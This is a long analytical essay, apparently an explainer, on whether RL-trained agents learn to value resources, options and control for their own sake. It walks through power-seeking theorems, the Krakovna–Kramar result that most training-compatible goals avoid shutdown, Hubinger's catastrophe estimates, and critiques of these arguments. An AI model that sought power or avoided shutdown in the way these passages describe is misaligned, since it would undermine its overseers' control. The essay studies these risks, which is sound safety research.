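# Why learned value may spread to resources, options and control

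## What is the argument, and when has a means become an end?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a computer desktop, and from time to time receives a reward, which is a number that rates how things are going. Training changes the agent so that its total reward increases. Many agents also learn to estimate how much reward is still to come in any situation they meet.

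Money, tools, spare computing time, open options and control over what happens next are useful in many tasks. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that an agent with almost any final goal has reason to pursue such things as means. A further argument is that if resources, options and control accompany reward in many tasks, the agent may learn to value them for themselves. It may then pursue them even where they are of no use.

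### Reward, return and value

A maze game from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the terms. The maze contains keys and chests. The agent adds a key to its inventory by walking over it. If it reaches a chest with at least one key, the chest opens and one key is used up. The agent earns reward for opening chests but not for picking up keys.

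The return from a given moment is all the reward that follows it, usually with a discount for delay:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Here $R_1$ is the reward on the next step and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If each chest gives a reward of 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, opening a chest on the third step from now adds 0.81 to the return.

A value function estimates the expected return, or total reward, from each state. Murphy's book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines value relative to a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions. A state's on-policy value is the return to expect if the agent follows that policy from there, while its optimal value is the return to expect if the agent acts as well as possible from there. For an agent that mostly walks into walls, a spot between a key and a chest has a high optimal value but a low on-policy value.

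The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out the basic difficulty, which is that the agent observes rewards but never observes value. It has to work the value out from what happens later. One answer is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton formalised in 1988. The agent does not wait to see how the whole game turns out. After each step it compares its estimate for the situation it has just left with the reward it received plus its own estimate for the situation it has just entered, and it moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new figure:

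$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)]$$

The part in square brackets is the error, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of it the agent corrects in each update. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, explains that the method needs no model of how the environment works, because the agent samples the environment by acting in it.

Suppose an agent in a short maze picks up a key on its first step and opens a chest on its second, which ends the run. All estimates start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

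| After run | Estimate with no key yet | Estimate with key in hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| many | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first run, only the chest produces an error, so only the situation just before it gains value. On the second run, the agent steps from a situation worth 0 into one worth 0.5, and the estimate for the earlier situation rises even though that step gave no reward. Value has moved backwards from the chest to the key. The key does lead to reward, and the estimates are approaching the correct values.

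A table with one entry per situation works for two situations but fails for a maze that the agent sees as coloured pixels, where almost every picture is new. The usual remedy is function approximation, which computes the estimate from features of the situation. The simplest version is a weighted sum, $\hat V(s) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots$, where $x_1$ might be the number of keys in hand. After each step, every weight changes by $\alpha$ times the error times the size of its feature. If the agent does better than estimated while holding a key, the weight on keys therefore rises, and so does the estimate for every other situation where it holds a key, including situations it has never seen. Neural networks build their own features, but they share this property.

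Suppose the agent has picked up every key in a larger maze. It holds $k$ keys, $c$ chests are still shut, and delay can be ignored. A competent agent will open as many chests as the smaller of the two numbers allows, so the correct value is $\min(k, c)$. But Langosco and colleagues trained their agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where $k$ is always the smaller number and the cruder estimate of one point per key is also exactly right. Neither formula produces an error in those mazes, so the training data doesn't favour one over the other. In a room with three keys and no chests, however, the correct value is 0 and the crude estimate is 3.

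### The five premises

The general argument takes the step from the crude formula to a lasting appetite for keys, and it makes that step for resources and options of every kind. It needs five premises:

1. In training, resources and open options go with higher return.
2. The network represents them, so that some internal quantity tracks them across tasks that look different.
3. The value estimate puts weight on these features themselves, rather than on their uses in particular contexts.
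4. That estimate shapes what the agent does.
5. The resulting tendency persists where the resources and options are useless.

In the key maze, premise 1 is true by construction, and premise 2 is easy to satisfy because a key always looks the same. Premise 2 is much harder to satisfy across many tasks, because nothing on a screen marks a key, a bank balance and a spare hour as the same kind of thing, and a network could do well by treating each separately. Premise 3 concerns the choice between $k$ and $\min(k, c)$.

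Premise 4 is a substantive assumption because temporal-difference learning only evaluates, and the agent still needs a method for picking actions. *Learning to Play* calls it the error part of trial and error. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, the agent estimates a value for each available action and mostly takes the one with the highest estimate, so a mistaken value leads directly to mistaken behaviour. In actor-critic methods, the actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates value and is used to train the actor. The actor's behaviour may not match the critic's estimates. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic of a single agent had learned different stand-ins for the real goal. Some other training methods, including REINFORCE, strengthen whatever actions preceded high return and can work without a value estimate. For agents trained without one, the argument has to rest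 on reinforced behaviour instead.

Premise 5 matters most to anyone worried about the conclusion, because the first four could all be true of an agent that drops its keys as soon as it sees that the last chest is open.

### Who expects this, and why

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, ask which goals a very capable system would acquire if developers trained it first to predict data and then by reward on a wide range of computer tasks. Their main heuristic is that, other things being equal, a system is more likely to learn goals that are "more consistently correlated with reward". They give three reasons why an unwanted goal might be correlated in this way. One is that a feature of the environment happens to accompany reward, and their example is resources. Many real tasks require the agent to acquire some, so training could repeatedly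 reinforce the goal of acquiring them. They compare this with the human wish for social approval, which was correlated with reproductive success among our ancestors and which people now pursue even in settings where it is not.

Ngo and colleagues grant that training on more varied tasks would remove many of these correlations, but those involving resources are harder to deal with this way. If every chest in training stands beside a red wall, a few mazes with the chests elsewhere will break the link between red walls and reward. Moving the chests doesn't break the link between keys and reward, because keys do open chests. Breaking that link takes mazes with more keys than anyone could use, and a developer has to think of including them.

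Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued in November 2024 that training may produce what Turner calls intrinsic power-seeking. The argument has six premises. First, people will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably. Second, doing so reinforces and generalises behaviour that completes tasks. Third, many tasks involve seeking power. Fourth, the AI will complete those tasks by seeking power. Fifth, training will therefore repeatedly reinforce power-seeking. Sixth, there is "a decent chance" that the reinforced circuits prioritise gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit. Turner calls these circuits "subshards"; a shard is a learned influence on behaviour that is active only in certain contexts.

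Five of Turner's six premises support the claim that training rewards power-seeking, which is premise 1 above with some detail about how it happens. The sixth combines what premises 2, 3 and 5 separate: whether the system has a general representation of power, whether training reinforces that representation or many local tricks, and whether the result persists once it is no longer useful. Turner's version does have the advantage of not needing a value function. It also does not rest on the theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which concerns what optimal agents do in environments with certain symmetries and so treats power purely as a means.

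In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), who works at the AI company Anthropic, emphasizes the length of the tasks a system is trained on. Hubinger argues that training a system to influence the world over long periods, as the head of a company does, directly rewards it for acquiring resources and power. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this route a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, the highest figure for any of the three routes to misaligned goals considered. It was still Hubinger's greatest concern of the three in November 2025, although the field had "yet to really meaningfully encounter it" because developers did little training on long-term goals in the real world. Hubinger saw a sign of where training was heading in Vending-Bench, a test in which a model has to run a business profitably over a long period. Developers used it only to evaluate models, but training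 on something similar would select for gathering resources and influence.

Hubinger's argument differs from Turner's on the question of means and ends. Hubinger expects long tasks to produce coherent agents with some long-term goal, which then behave well in training to keep that goal. Such an agent wants resources as a means to something else. The argument supports premise 1 and doesn't need premise 5.

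*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a companion to the scenario *AI 2027*, states most clearly that the means itself might become the goal. Among the goals an imagined future system might have, it lists a drive to accumulate resources, held as a terminal goal, meaning one sought for itself. It also gives two objections. The first is that a drive for resources is rather specific compared with all the other stand-ins for reward that a system could learn. The second is that the goals the developers intended would predict reward well too, so it is unclear why the system wouldn't learn those instead. The three forecasters put the chance that stand-in goals would feature prominently at 50%, 80% and 50%. These estimates cover all stand-ins, including ones such as a fondness for making score counters go up, so they are weak evidence about resources in particular.

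### Telling a means from an end

In the ordinary philosophical sense, something has instrumental value if it is valuable as a means to some end, and intrinsic value if it is valuable whether or not it is a means to anything. *Intrinsic values*, a University of Hong Kong teaching page, adds that one thing can have both. For example, an agent in a maze may want a key both to open chests and for its own sake. As long as there are chests to open, either motive would lead the agent along the same path, so an observer couldn't tell from the path which motive was at work.

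A means can be told apart from an end by whether people still pursue it once it is no longer useful. Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, observes that people don't usually drive to the supermarket if they know the chocolate is gone. The trip was a means, so they have no reason to make it once they stop believing it will get them chocolate.

How bad would it be if the trip did not lapse? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, have a precise answer for one case. Let $r$ be the true reward and $V_*$ the optimal value of each state. A substitute reward $\hat r$ conflates the two if, after rescaling and shifting, it equals

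$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

with $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. Their example has three states. The agent waits a long time in a common state that pays 0, passes through an intermediate state that costs 1, reaches a goal that pays a large amount $M$, and returns to the start. It may also stay in the intermediate state for as long as it likes. Say $M$ is 20, the wait averages 50 steps, and the substitute reward pays 1 for the intermediate state instead of charging 1. A full round takes 52 steps and earns 21 by the substitute, or about 0.4 a step. Sitting in the intermediate state earns 1 a step, so an agent that maximises the substitute sits there for ever. By the true reward it gets −1 a step, the worst result possible, when it could have had about 0.37. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this effect once $M$ is large enough and the wait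 long enough.

In their case, people build the mistake into the reward, for instance by inferring the reward from human choices that already reflect what the person expects to happen later. The five premises describe an agent with a correct reward, so the confusion would have to arise inside the agent. The theorem therefore bears on how much harm such a confusion can do, but not on how often training produces one.

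A more basic doubt is whether the distinction means anything for a learned system. TurnTrout had predicted that AI agents would seek power in ways that don't seem to belong to any larger plan. In a reply to that post, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that such an "intrinsic" drive for power looks just like the familiar instrumental one. A flexible agent that faces a wide variety of tasks ought to keep some savings and buy a little more computing power than it needs, even if it cannot name the use, much as people buy insurance. The precaution is usually wasted but occasionally useful. gwern also argued that the distinction depends on the level of description, because at some point an agent has to stop deliberating and act. A muscle "intrinsically" contracts when the signal comes, but nobody concludes that contraction is one of the person's final goals.

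According to another commenter, Turner answered that the circuits are not little agents with their own desires, and that the agent as a whole would seek power even though no broader plan required it. This answer describes the difference but doesn't explain how to observe it.

Gwern is right about ordinary circumstances. Suppose a spare key has probability $p$ of opening a chest $n$ steps from now, and the agent gives up $c$ in reward to fetch it. Fetching the key is sensible whenever $p\gamma^n$ is greater than $c$. If $c$ is small enough, a one-in-fifty chance justifies the detour. The agent doesn't need to calculate this, because a rule of thumb shaped by training is enough. So an observer who sees the agent take a key it probably won't need learns nothing about which kind of drive it has.

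The ambiguity disappears when $p$ is exactly zero and the agent can know this. We can then define a context-free want in a testable way, as a tendency to pursue something that persists where it no longer helps to get anything else. The corresponding experiment is a useless-means test, in which the resource or option is still available but can no longer affect reward. In the maze, the last chest is open, no more will appear, and a key lies at the end of a long corridor. Fetching the key should also require the agent to give something up, because an indifferent agent may pick up keys that lie in its way. The most an agent will give up for a useless key then measures how strong the want is.

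The definition concerns behaviour, so a persistent habit of grabbing keys counts as much as a deliberate plan to collect them. Gwern could fairly say that the habit was instrumental when training produced it, but the distinction still matters in practice. If an agent hoards computing power because it might be useful, its operators can stop the hoarding by ensuring that the extra power can't be useful and letting the agent see this. That remedy fails if the agent's want is context-free.

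The requirement that the agent could know the means is no longer useful is hard to meet. An agent trained only in mazes where keys are scarce has had no chance to learn what a surplus is. If it keeps collecting keys it can't use, as the agents of Langosco and colleagues did, the cause may be a false expectation about what keys will do. Similarly, driving to the supermarket without having heard that the chocolate is gone isn't evidence of a love of driving. If the agent understands instructions, the experimenter can tell it that the keys are now worthless and check that it can repeat and apply the fact. If it doesn't, a better experiment is to let it keep learning in mazes where keys are useless and record whether, and how quickly, it collects fewer of them.

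## Are open options worth anything to an agent that is still learning?

According to Premise 1, resources and open options correlate with higher return during training. This is close to a truism for an agent that always acts optimally, because it can ignore any option it doesn't need. But agents in training make mistakes, try things at random and often don't know where their options lead. An extra option may be worth nothing to them and can even lower their return.

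### An extra door

Suppose an agent is in a room with one door, A, which pays 0.7. Now add a door B that pays 0.2. The optimal value of the room is the larger of the two numbers, so it stays at 0.7. The same reasoning holds in general, because optimal value takes a maximum over the available actions:

$$V_*(s) = \max_a Q_*(s, a)$$

Here $Q_*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Adding an option can raise the highest of these values but can't lower it, provided only that the new option is free and leaves the old ones unchanged.

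To see how much options help on average, suppose each door pays a random amount, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the others. The chance that all $n$ doors pay less than $x$ is $x^n$, so the best of them pays on average

$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

For an agent that picks the best door, one door is worth 0.5 on average, two are worth 0.67 and nine are worth 0.9. An agent that picks at random gets 0.5 on average, however many doors there are.

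Most learning agents fall somewhere between these extremes. In a common scheme, the agent takes a random action on a fixed share of its steps, so that it keeps discovering things, and otherwise takes the action it thinks best. If that share is 20%, the agent in the room with doors A and B gets $0.8 \times 0.7$ from its deliberate choices and $0.2 \times 0.45$ from its random ones, for a total of 0.65. It got 0.7 before door B existed, so the extra option has lowered its total by 0.05.

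If door B paid 0.9 instead, the same agent would get 0.88 with both doors, but only after finding out that B was better. While it still favoured A it would get 0.72. So the on-policy value of an option depends on how good the option is and on whether the agent has learned this yet. Averaged over random doors, options still help an agent that knows what they pay:

| Number of doors | Always picks the best | Random 20% of the time | Always random |
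|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

An agent that chooses at random a fifth of the time loses exactly a fifth of the gain from having more doors. In this simple setting, then, having more options doesn't raise return at the start of training, but it raises return more as the agent gets better at choosing.

Which of these values the agent's own estimate approaches depends on the algorithm. Q-learning updates its estimate for an action towards

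$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. An otherwise similar algorithm, SARSA, updates towards

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action the agent really takes next. (The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action.) Ignoring delay, Q-learning will come to value a corridor leading to doors A and B at 0.7, and SARSA will value it at 0.65. Offered a second corridor that leads to door A alone, a Q-learner would be indifferent between them, while a SARSA agent would prefer the one with fewer options. The critic in an actor-critic method is usually closer to SARSA, since it estimates the return that the actor is really getting.

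Q-learning can also overvalue having more options, because its update takes the maximum of several estimates, some of which are too high. Suppose every door gives a reward of 0.5, but the agent's estimate for each is off by 0.1, equally likely to be too high or too low. With one door, the errors cancel out on average. With two, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the larger estimate averages 0.55. With five, the largest averages 0.59. A Q-learner that is still learning would therefore, on average, rate the room with five doors above the room with one. The effect fades as the agent tries each door more often, and variants such as double Q-learning reduce it. This bias doesn't support premise 1, because the actual return is the same in both rooms.

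### Options and uncertainty about the task

The main reason to keep options open is that one may not yet know what one will need, and an example with fixed rewards behind each door leaves this out. If there are two equally likely tasks, one might give a reward of 1 behind door A and nothing behind door B, and the other the reverse. An agent with only one door gets 0.5 on average. An agent with both doors gets 1 if it is told which task it has before choosing. Otherwise it has to guess, and it still averages 0.5. The second door is therefore worth 0.5, but only to an agent that knows its task when it chooses.

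Most real cases lie in between. If the agent gets a hint that is right with probability $q$, and $q$ is at least a half, it should follow the hint and will get $q$ on average. The second door then adds $q - 0.5$. If keeping that door open reduces the reward by 0.1, the agent gains from doing so only when the hint is right more than 60% of the time.

The agent must also have learned to use the message that names the task. Early in training it may ignore the message, and then it gets 0.5 with both doors, the same as if it had received no message. The second door is useful because the agent has to secure it before learning which door it needs. If it learns the task first, it can secure only the right door. Similarly, a robot that charges its battery overnight for unknown errands has a use for spare capacity, but if it knows it will make a single short trip, it needs only enough charge for that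 trip.

The economist David Kreps put the point in general form in 1979, in a paper on the preference for flexibility. Kreps considered people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Suppose that someone ranks menus consistently and never ranks a menu below a smaller one that it contains. Suppose also that if some extra items add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing once the menu has grown in other ways. Kreps proved that this person ranks menus as if by the formula

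$$U(M) = \sum_s \max_{x \in M} u_s(x),$$

where each $s$ is a possible future state of the person's tastes and $u_s$ rates the items in that state. The two tasks above are a special case with two states. A menu that contains both doors scores 1, and a menu with either door alone scores 0.5.

In this formula, a menu's value comes only from the items the person may end up picking. Taken at face value, this makes the preference for flexibility purely instrumental. But Kreps derives the states from the person's choices, so a consistent preference for larger menus can always be explained as prudence about future tastes. gwern's objection to the idea of an intrinsic drive for power faces the same ambiguity, which a useless-means test avoids by removing the uncertainty.

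### POWER

Turner and his co-authors carry the same calculation over to whole environments. Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a situation as the optimal value an agent can get from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The definition of POWER subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for being in the current situation, because the agent can't control being there already. The fraction in front turns a total into something like an average per step, so it stays finite for an agent that looks far ahead. POWER counts an agent's influence over its future only where it helps the agent get reward, whereas empowerment measures how much the agent's actions can influence its future situation, whatever that situation is worth.

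*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a 2019 post by Alex Turner and Logan Riggs, illustrates an early version of the work with a small example. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent moving between situations.) The agent can eat candy at once, or wait and then choose between eating chocolate and hugging a friend. Each of these three endings lasts forever, and every situation has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that looks far ahead wants the best of the three endings, so the POWER of its starting point is 3/4. It should wait whenever chocolate or the hug is best, which is true for two thirds of reward functions. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the candy with the reward for waiting itself, and each is better half the time. Keeping options open is therefore the better choice more often for an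 agent with a longer horizon.

The theorems generalise this without assuming that rewards are uniform. Suppose an agent can go left or right into separate regions, and everything it could do on the left has a counterpart on the right. For any reward function, Turner and colleagues consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the situations, and prove that right is the better choice in at least as many of these versions as left. Whenever left is strictly better, exchanging the rewards of matching situations makes right strictly better, and each exchange gives a different reward function, so the versions that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right. A related theorem shows that agents that maximise their average reward over the long run tend to avoid any single state they can't leave. Models of this kind often represent being shut down as such a state.

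This result counts reward functions. It doesn't give the probability that a particular agent has a particular reward, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, because some of the reassigned versions may be much more likely than others in practice. It also doesn't establish that agents accumulate resources, which they only conjecture. Their own counterexample shows that more POWER isn't always better, even for an optimal agent. The agent chooses between a path to a situation with a POWER of 3/4 and a path to one with a POWER of 2/3. For two thirds of reward functions drawn at random, the optimal agent takes the path to lower POWER, because the other path is a detour. POWER measures how well the agent could do on average, while the count measures only how often a path is best. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that an agent's options cannot always be ranked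 by power.

The definition also uses optimal value, so it includes skills the agent may not have. Turner and colleagues point out that some sequence of actions would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In their example, an agent has an enormous number of possible actions. From the start, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one ending and half to another. On the right there are three endings, but only one action leads to each of the first two, and all the others lead to the third. An agent exploring at random will almost certainly never find the two rare endings.

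With rewards for the endings uniform between 0 and 1, the average values come out as follows:

| What the agent can do | At the start | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Knows all but the two rare actions | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Knows everything | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The right-hand side has more POWER by the official definition, but an agent halfway through learning is better off on the left. Training that rewards this agent for what it achieves will favour going left until the agent finds the rare actions, if it ever does. A learning agent's return therefore depends on the options it can use, which may differ from the options that exist.

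The same holds for resources. Money opens up options in a town but, as the 2019 post notes, would be less help to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri. It is also no help to an agent in town that hasn't learned to buy anything. Premise 1 is therefore most plausible for resources that an agent learns to use early and needs in many tasks.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real agents are seldom optimal, so two later papers tried to drop the assumption of optimality or to include training in the model. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace optimality with a condition they call retargetability, which applies to procedures that take in some setting, such as a reward function, and choose an outcome. Suppose Pac-Man can either be killed by a ghost or survive with a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned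 to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest utility in two of them, and a fruit does in the other four. Whenever a retargetable procedure chooses death, swapping death's utility with that of either fruit makes it choose that fruit instead.

More generally, suppose that each setting that makes the procedure pick from a small set of outcomes has $n$ rearrangements that make it pick from a larger set, and that no two settings share a rearrangement. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller. This strengthens the earlier theorem, which guaranteed only that at least half of the settings would lead to the larger set. In one of the original toy environments, Turner and Tadepalli show that at least three quarters of the rearranged reward functions favour avoiding the dead end, up from the earlier guarantee of a half.

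The condition covers some agents that learn, such as one choosing its first move in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent has five actions and learns how much reward each gives by trying them, with some random exploration. For every reward function that leads it to settle on "down", four rearrangements of that function lead it to settle on a different action.

But a purely random chooser meets the condition too. It picks one of the other four actions 80% of the time whatever the rewards are, so Turner and Tadepalli count it as tending towards the larger set. Yet extra options are worth nothing to a random chooser, as in the doors example. Retargetability predicts which outcomes a procedure will tend to produce, but premise 1 requires that the agent gets more return when it has more options.

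In another of their cases, going down is the only first move that doesn't kill the player. Most reward functions over the whole game make going down optimal, because staying alive gives access to more endings. But a procedure that only compares the immediate rewards of the five moves will tend to choose one of the other four, which kills the player. The tendency to survive requires an agent that can aim at distant outcomes, and an agent that has just started learning can't yet do that.

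Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what happens if training has narrowed the goals an agent could have. They define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions under which the trained agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so this set includes goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end. They assume that the agent acquires a random goal from this set.

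They then put the agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. It can shut down, which gives a reward once, or go on to other states, some of which it can visit repeatedly. Say the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent can reach one of these repeatable states on the next step and stay there. Its discounted visits add up to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so shutting down is optimal only if its reward is at least ten times that state's reward. If so, swapping the two rewards means shutdown is no longer optimal. The swap doesn't affect how well the goal fits the training data, because the agent never saw either state in training. With $n$ suitable repeatable states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so nine such states give at least 90%.

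This result comes closer to a claim about trained agents, but it rests on assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list and would like to see relaxed. One is that rewards are never negative. Designers often penalize an agent slightly for every step so that it finishes quickly, and that can reverse the result. If the penalty for staying in a repeatable state is 0.1 per step, the total penalty is 1, so an agent that could shut down for a single penalty of 0.1 should do so. In such tasks, an agent gets a higher return by finishing and giving up its remaining options.

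The random draw is a bigger assumption. If training favoured some compatible goals over others, a count of goals would no longer give the probability of a behaviour. Training seems to have favoured one goal in the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues, which ignored the coin in the new setting and ran to the end of the level. Even if every assumption held, survival would matter in this theorem, as in the original one, only as a means to whatever goal the agent had learned.

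### What the theorems leave open

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the fullest case against drawing alarming conclusions from these results. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) continues the criticism in the 2024 working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

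Thorstad's first objection to the theorems themselves is that they mostly concern avoiding shutdown. An agent might avoid shutdown in order to help people, with no interest in controlling anyone. This is a fair objection to an argument for catastrophe, but premise 1 is a much weaker claim. If staying switched on helps an agent finish useful work, then that option correlates with return, whatever the agent does with it. The objection is stronger for resources, where Turner and colleagues have only their conjecture.

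Thorstad's next objection is more relevant to premise 1. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent will realise that Dreamland's states are all much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but points out that it gives up the method of counting states that the theorem depends on.

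The doors example suggests a reply. The best of $n$ doors is worth $n/(n+1)$ only if their rewards vary independently. If every door gives the same random reward, a thousand doors are worth 0.5, the same as one. Dreamland adds many states, but they differ little in anything a task is likely to reward. Options matter to return when they differ in ways that matter to the tasks, and a spare key or an hour of computing time may do so where an extra sheep does not. But we have to look at the actual tasks to know which options differ in this way, so accepting this reply means accepting Thorstad's main point.

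Thorstad also argues that the reshuffled reward functions are "motivationally inert", meaning that we can learn little about how an agent does behave from how it would behave if its values were rearranged. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, the person would rob her, but that doesn't mean they could easily have turned out that way. Adding more crimes to the list of options increases the number of rearrangements that favor crime without making a life of crime any more likely.

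Krakovna and Kramar offer a partial answer, since they keep only the goals that fit the agent's training and rearrange rewards only in situations it never saw. But they assume that training picks among those goals at random, which raises Thorstad's question again. Turner and Riggs anticipated a related worry in 2019, when they compared the theory with evidence that typing random strings will usually blow up your computer. Even if you didn't plan to type at random, you would want to know what causes the explosions before using the computer. That is a good reason to study the danger, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is when goals aren't chosen at random.

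Thorstad's argument about the agents that learned to collect keys is weaker. When asked about a strategy of collecting keys without opening chests, the language model GPT-4o replied that hoarding them would be counterproductive. Thorstad takes this as a sign that broadly trained systems are less likely to make the mistake. The reply shows that the model can work out what a key is for when someone describes the game, but not how an agent would act after long training in which collecting keys had always led to reward.

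Turner later criticised the original result too, adding a note to the top of the 2019 post in May 2023 that called it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner thought the post was badly unrealistic about what reward does in reinforcement learning. The theory treats a reward function as the agent's goal and derives what would be optimal. In training, however, reward is a signal that changes the network, and nothing guarantees that the resulting agent will try to maximise it. Turner thought the later work with Tadepalli treated reward more realistically. That paper still uses reward functions as a loose description of a trained agent's goals, but with the caveat, in a footnote, that reward need not produce an agent that robustly seeks it.

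This verdict undermines any direct inference from "most reward functions favour keeping options open" to "trained agents will want power". It doesn't affect premise 1, in which reward is only the signal used in training. If reward strengthens whatever the agent did before getting it, we need to measure the return the agent actually gets during training when it has more options. None of the theorems provides that measurement, but it would be simple to make. One could save copies of an agent at several points in training, start each copy in matched situations with and without a spare key or a larger budget, and compare the returns. If the doors example is a good guide, the difference will be close to zero at first and will grow as the agent gets more skilled, but only in tasks where the extra resource is sometimes needed.

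## Would a trained network represent resources and options at all?

An agent can learn to value only what its network computes. Suppose extra options raise an agent's return. If nothing inside the network varies with the number of options, the agent can't learn that options are good in general. It will instead learn many separate facts, such as that a particular junction or key is good. Premise 2 is that some internal quantity tracks resources or options across tasks that look different. How plausible this is depends on which quantity we mean, because people use "power" for a stock of resources, for open options and for control.

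### Resources, options and control

A stock of resources is the easiest to represent. If the maze game shows the agent's inventory on the screen, the network only has to recognise and count the keys. If it doesn't, the network has to remember each key the agent has picked up or used, which is harder but still only requires a record of past events.

The number of open options depends on things that haven't happened. Suppose the agent is at a junction with three corridors. To count its options, the network has to work out where each corridor leads, whether the agent has a key for any locked door on the way, and whether two of the corridors end in the same room. Two junctions that look identical can therefore offer different numbers of options.

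Control depends on how outcomes respond to actions. Suppose a trapdoor at the junction drops the agent into one of three rooms at random, whatever it does. Three futures are possible, but the agent has no say in which one it gets. Now replace the trapdoor with corridors that each lead to their own room 80% of the time and to each of the other two rooms 10% of the time. By choosing a corridor, the agent can move its chance of reaching any given room between 10% and 80%. A simple measure of its control over an outcome $o$ is the size of that range:

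$$\max_a P(o \mid a) - \min_a P(o \mid a)$$

This is 0 for the trapdoor and 0.7 for the unreliable corridors. To compute it, the network has to predict the results of actions that the agent won't take.

An agent can have one of these without the others. A sack of keys in a maze with no doors is a large stock that gives the agent no extra options, and the trapdoor leads to several possible futures without giving the agent control over which one occurs. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) draws similar distinctions in its survey of world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change. It separates the questions of which entities persist, which changes are controllable and which futures are reachable, and argues that an internal state suited to one question isn't interchangeable with a state suited to another.

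An agent trained only on reward may not need to answer any of these questions. Temporal-difference learning can give a junction with three useful corridors a high estimate even if nothing in the network counts corridors. Premise 2 therefore needs some reason to expect the network to learn a general summary of resources and options.

### Summaries that different learners should find

One possible reason comes from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, in the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. Wentworth observes that we usually describe a piece of the world by summarising how it affects things far away, and a short summary is often enough. For example, to predict how a distant star will pull on its neighbours, you need to know its mass and position but not how its plasma moves. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many kinds of learner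 will arrive at roughly the same ones.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a precise version. A latent is a hidden quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of a system. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \quad \text{(mediation)}$$

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \quad \text{(redundancy)}$$

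Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed box. You can work out the temperature from any small region of the gas, which is redundancy. Once you know the temperature, the details of one region don't help you predict the details of another some distance away, which is mediation.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the gas but explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, as long as Bob's also satisfies mediation. This is because Bob's latent has to carry everything the two regions have in common, including the temperature. They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee.

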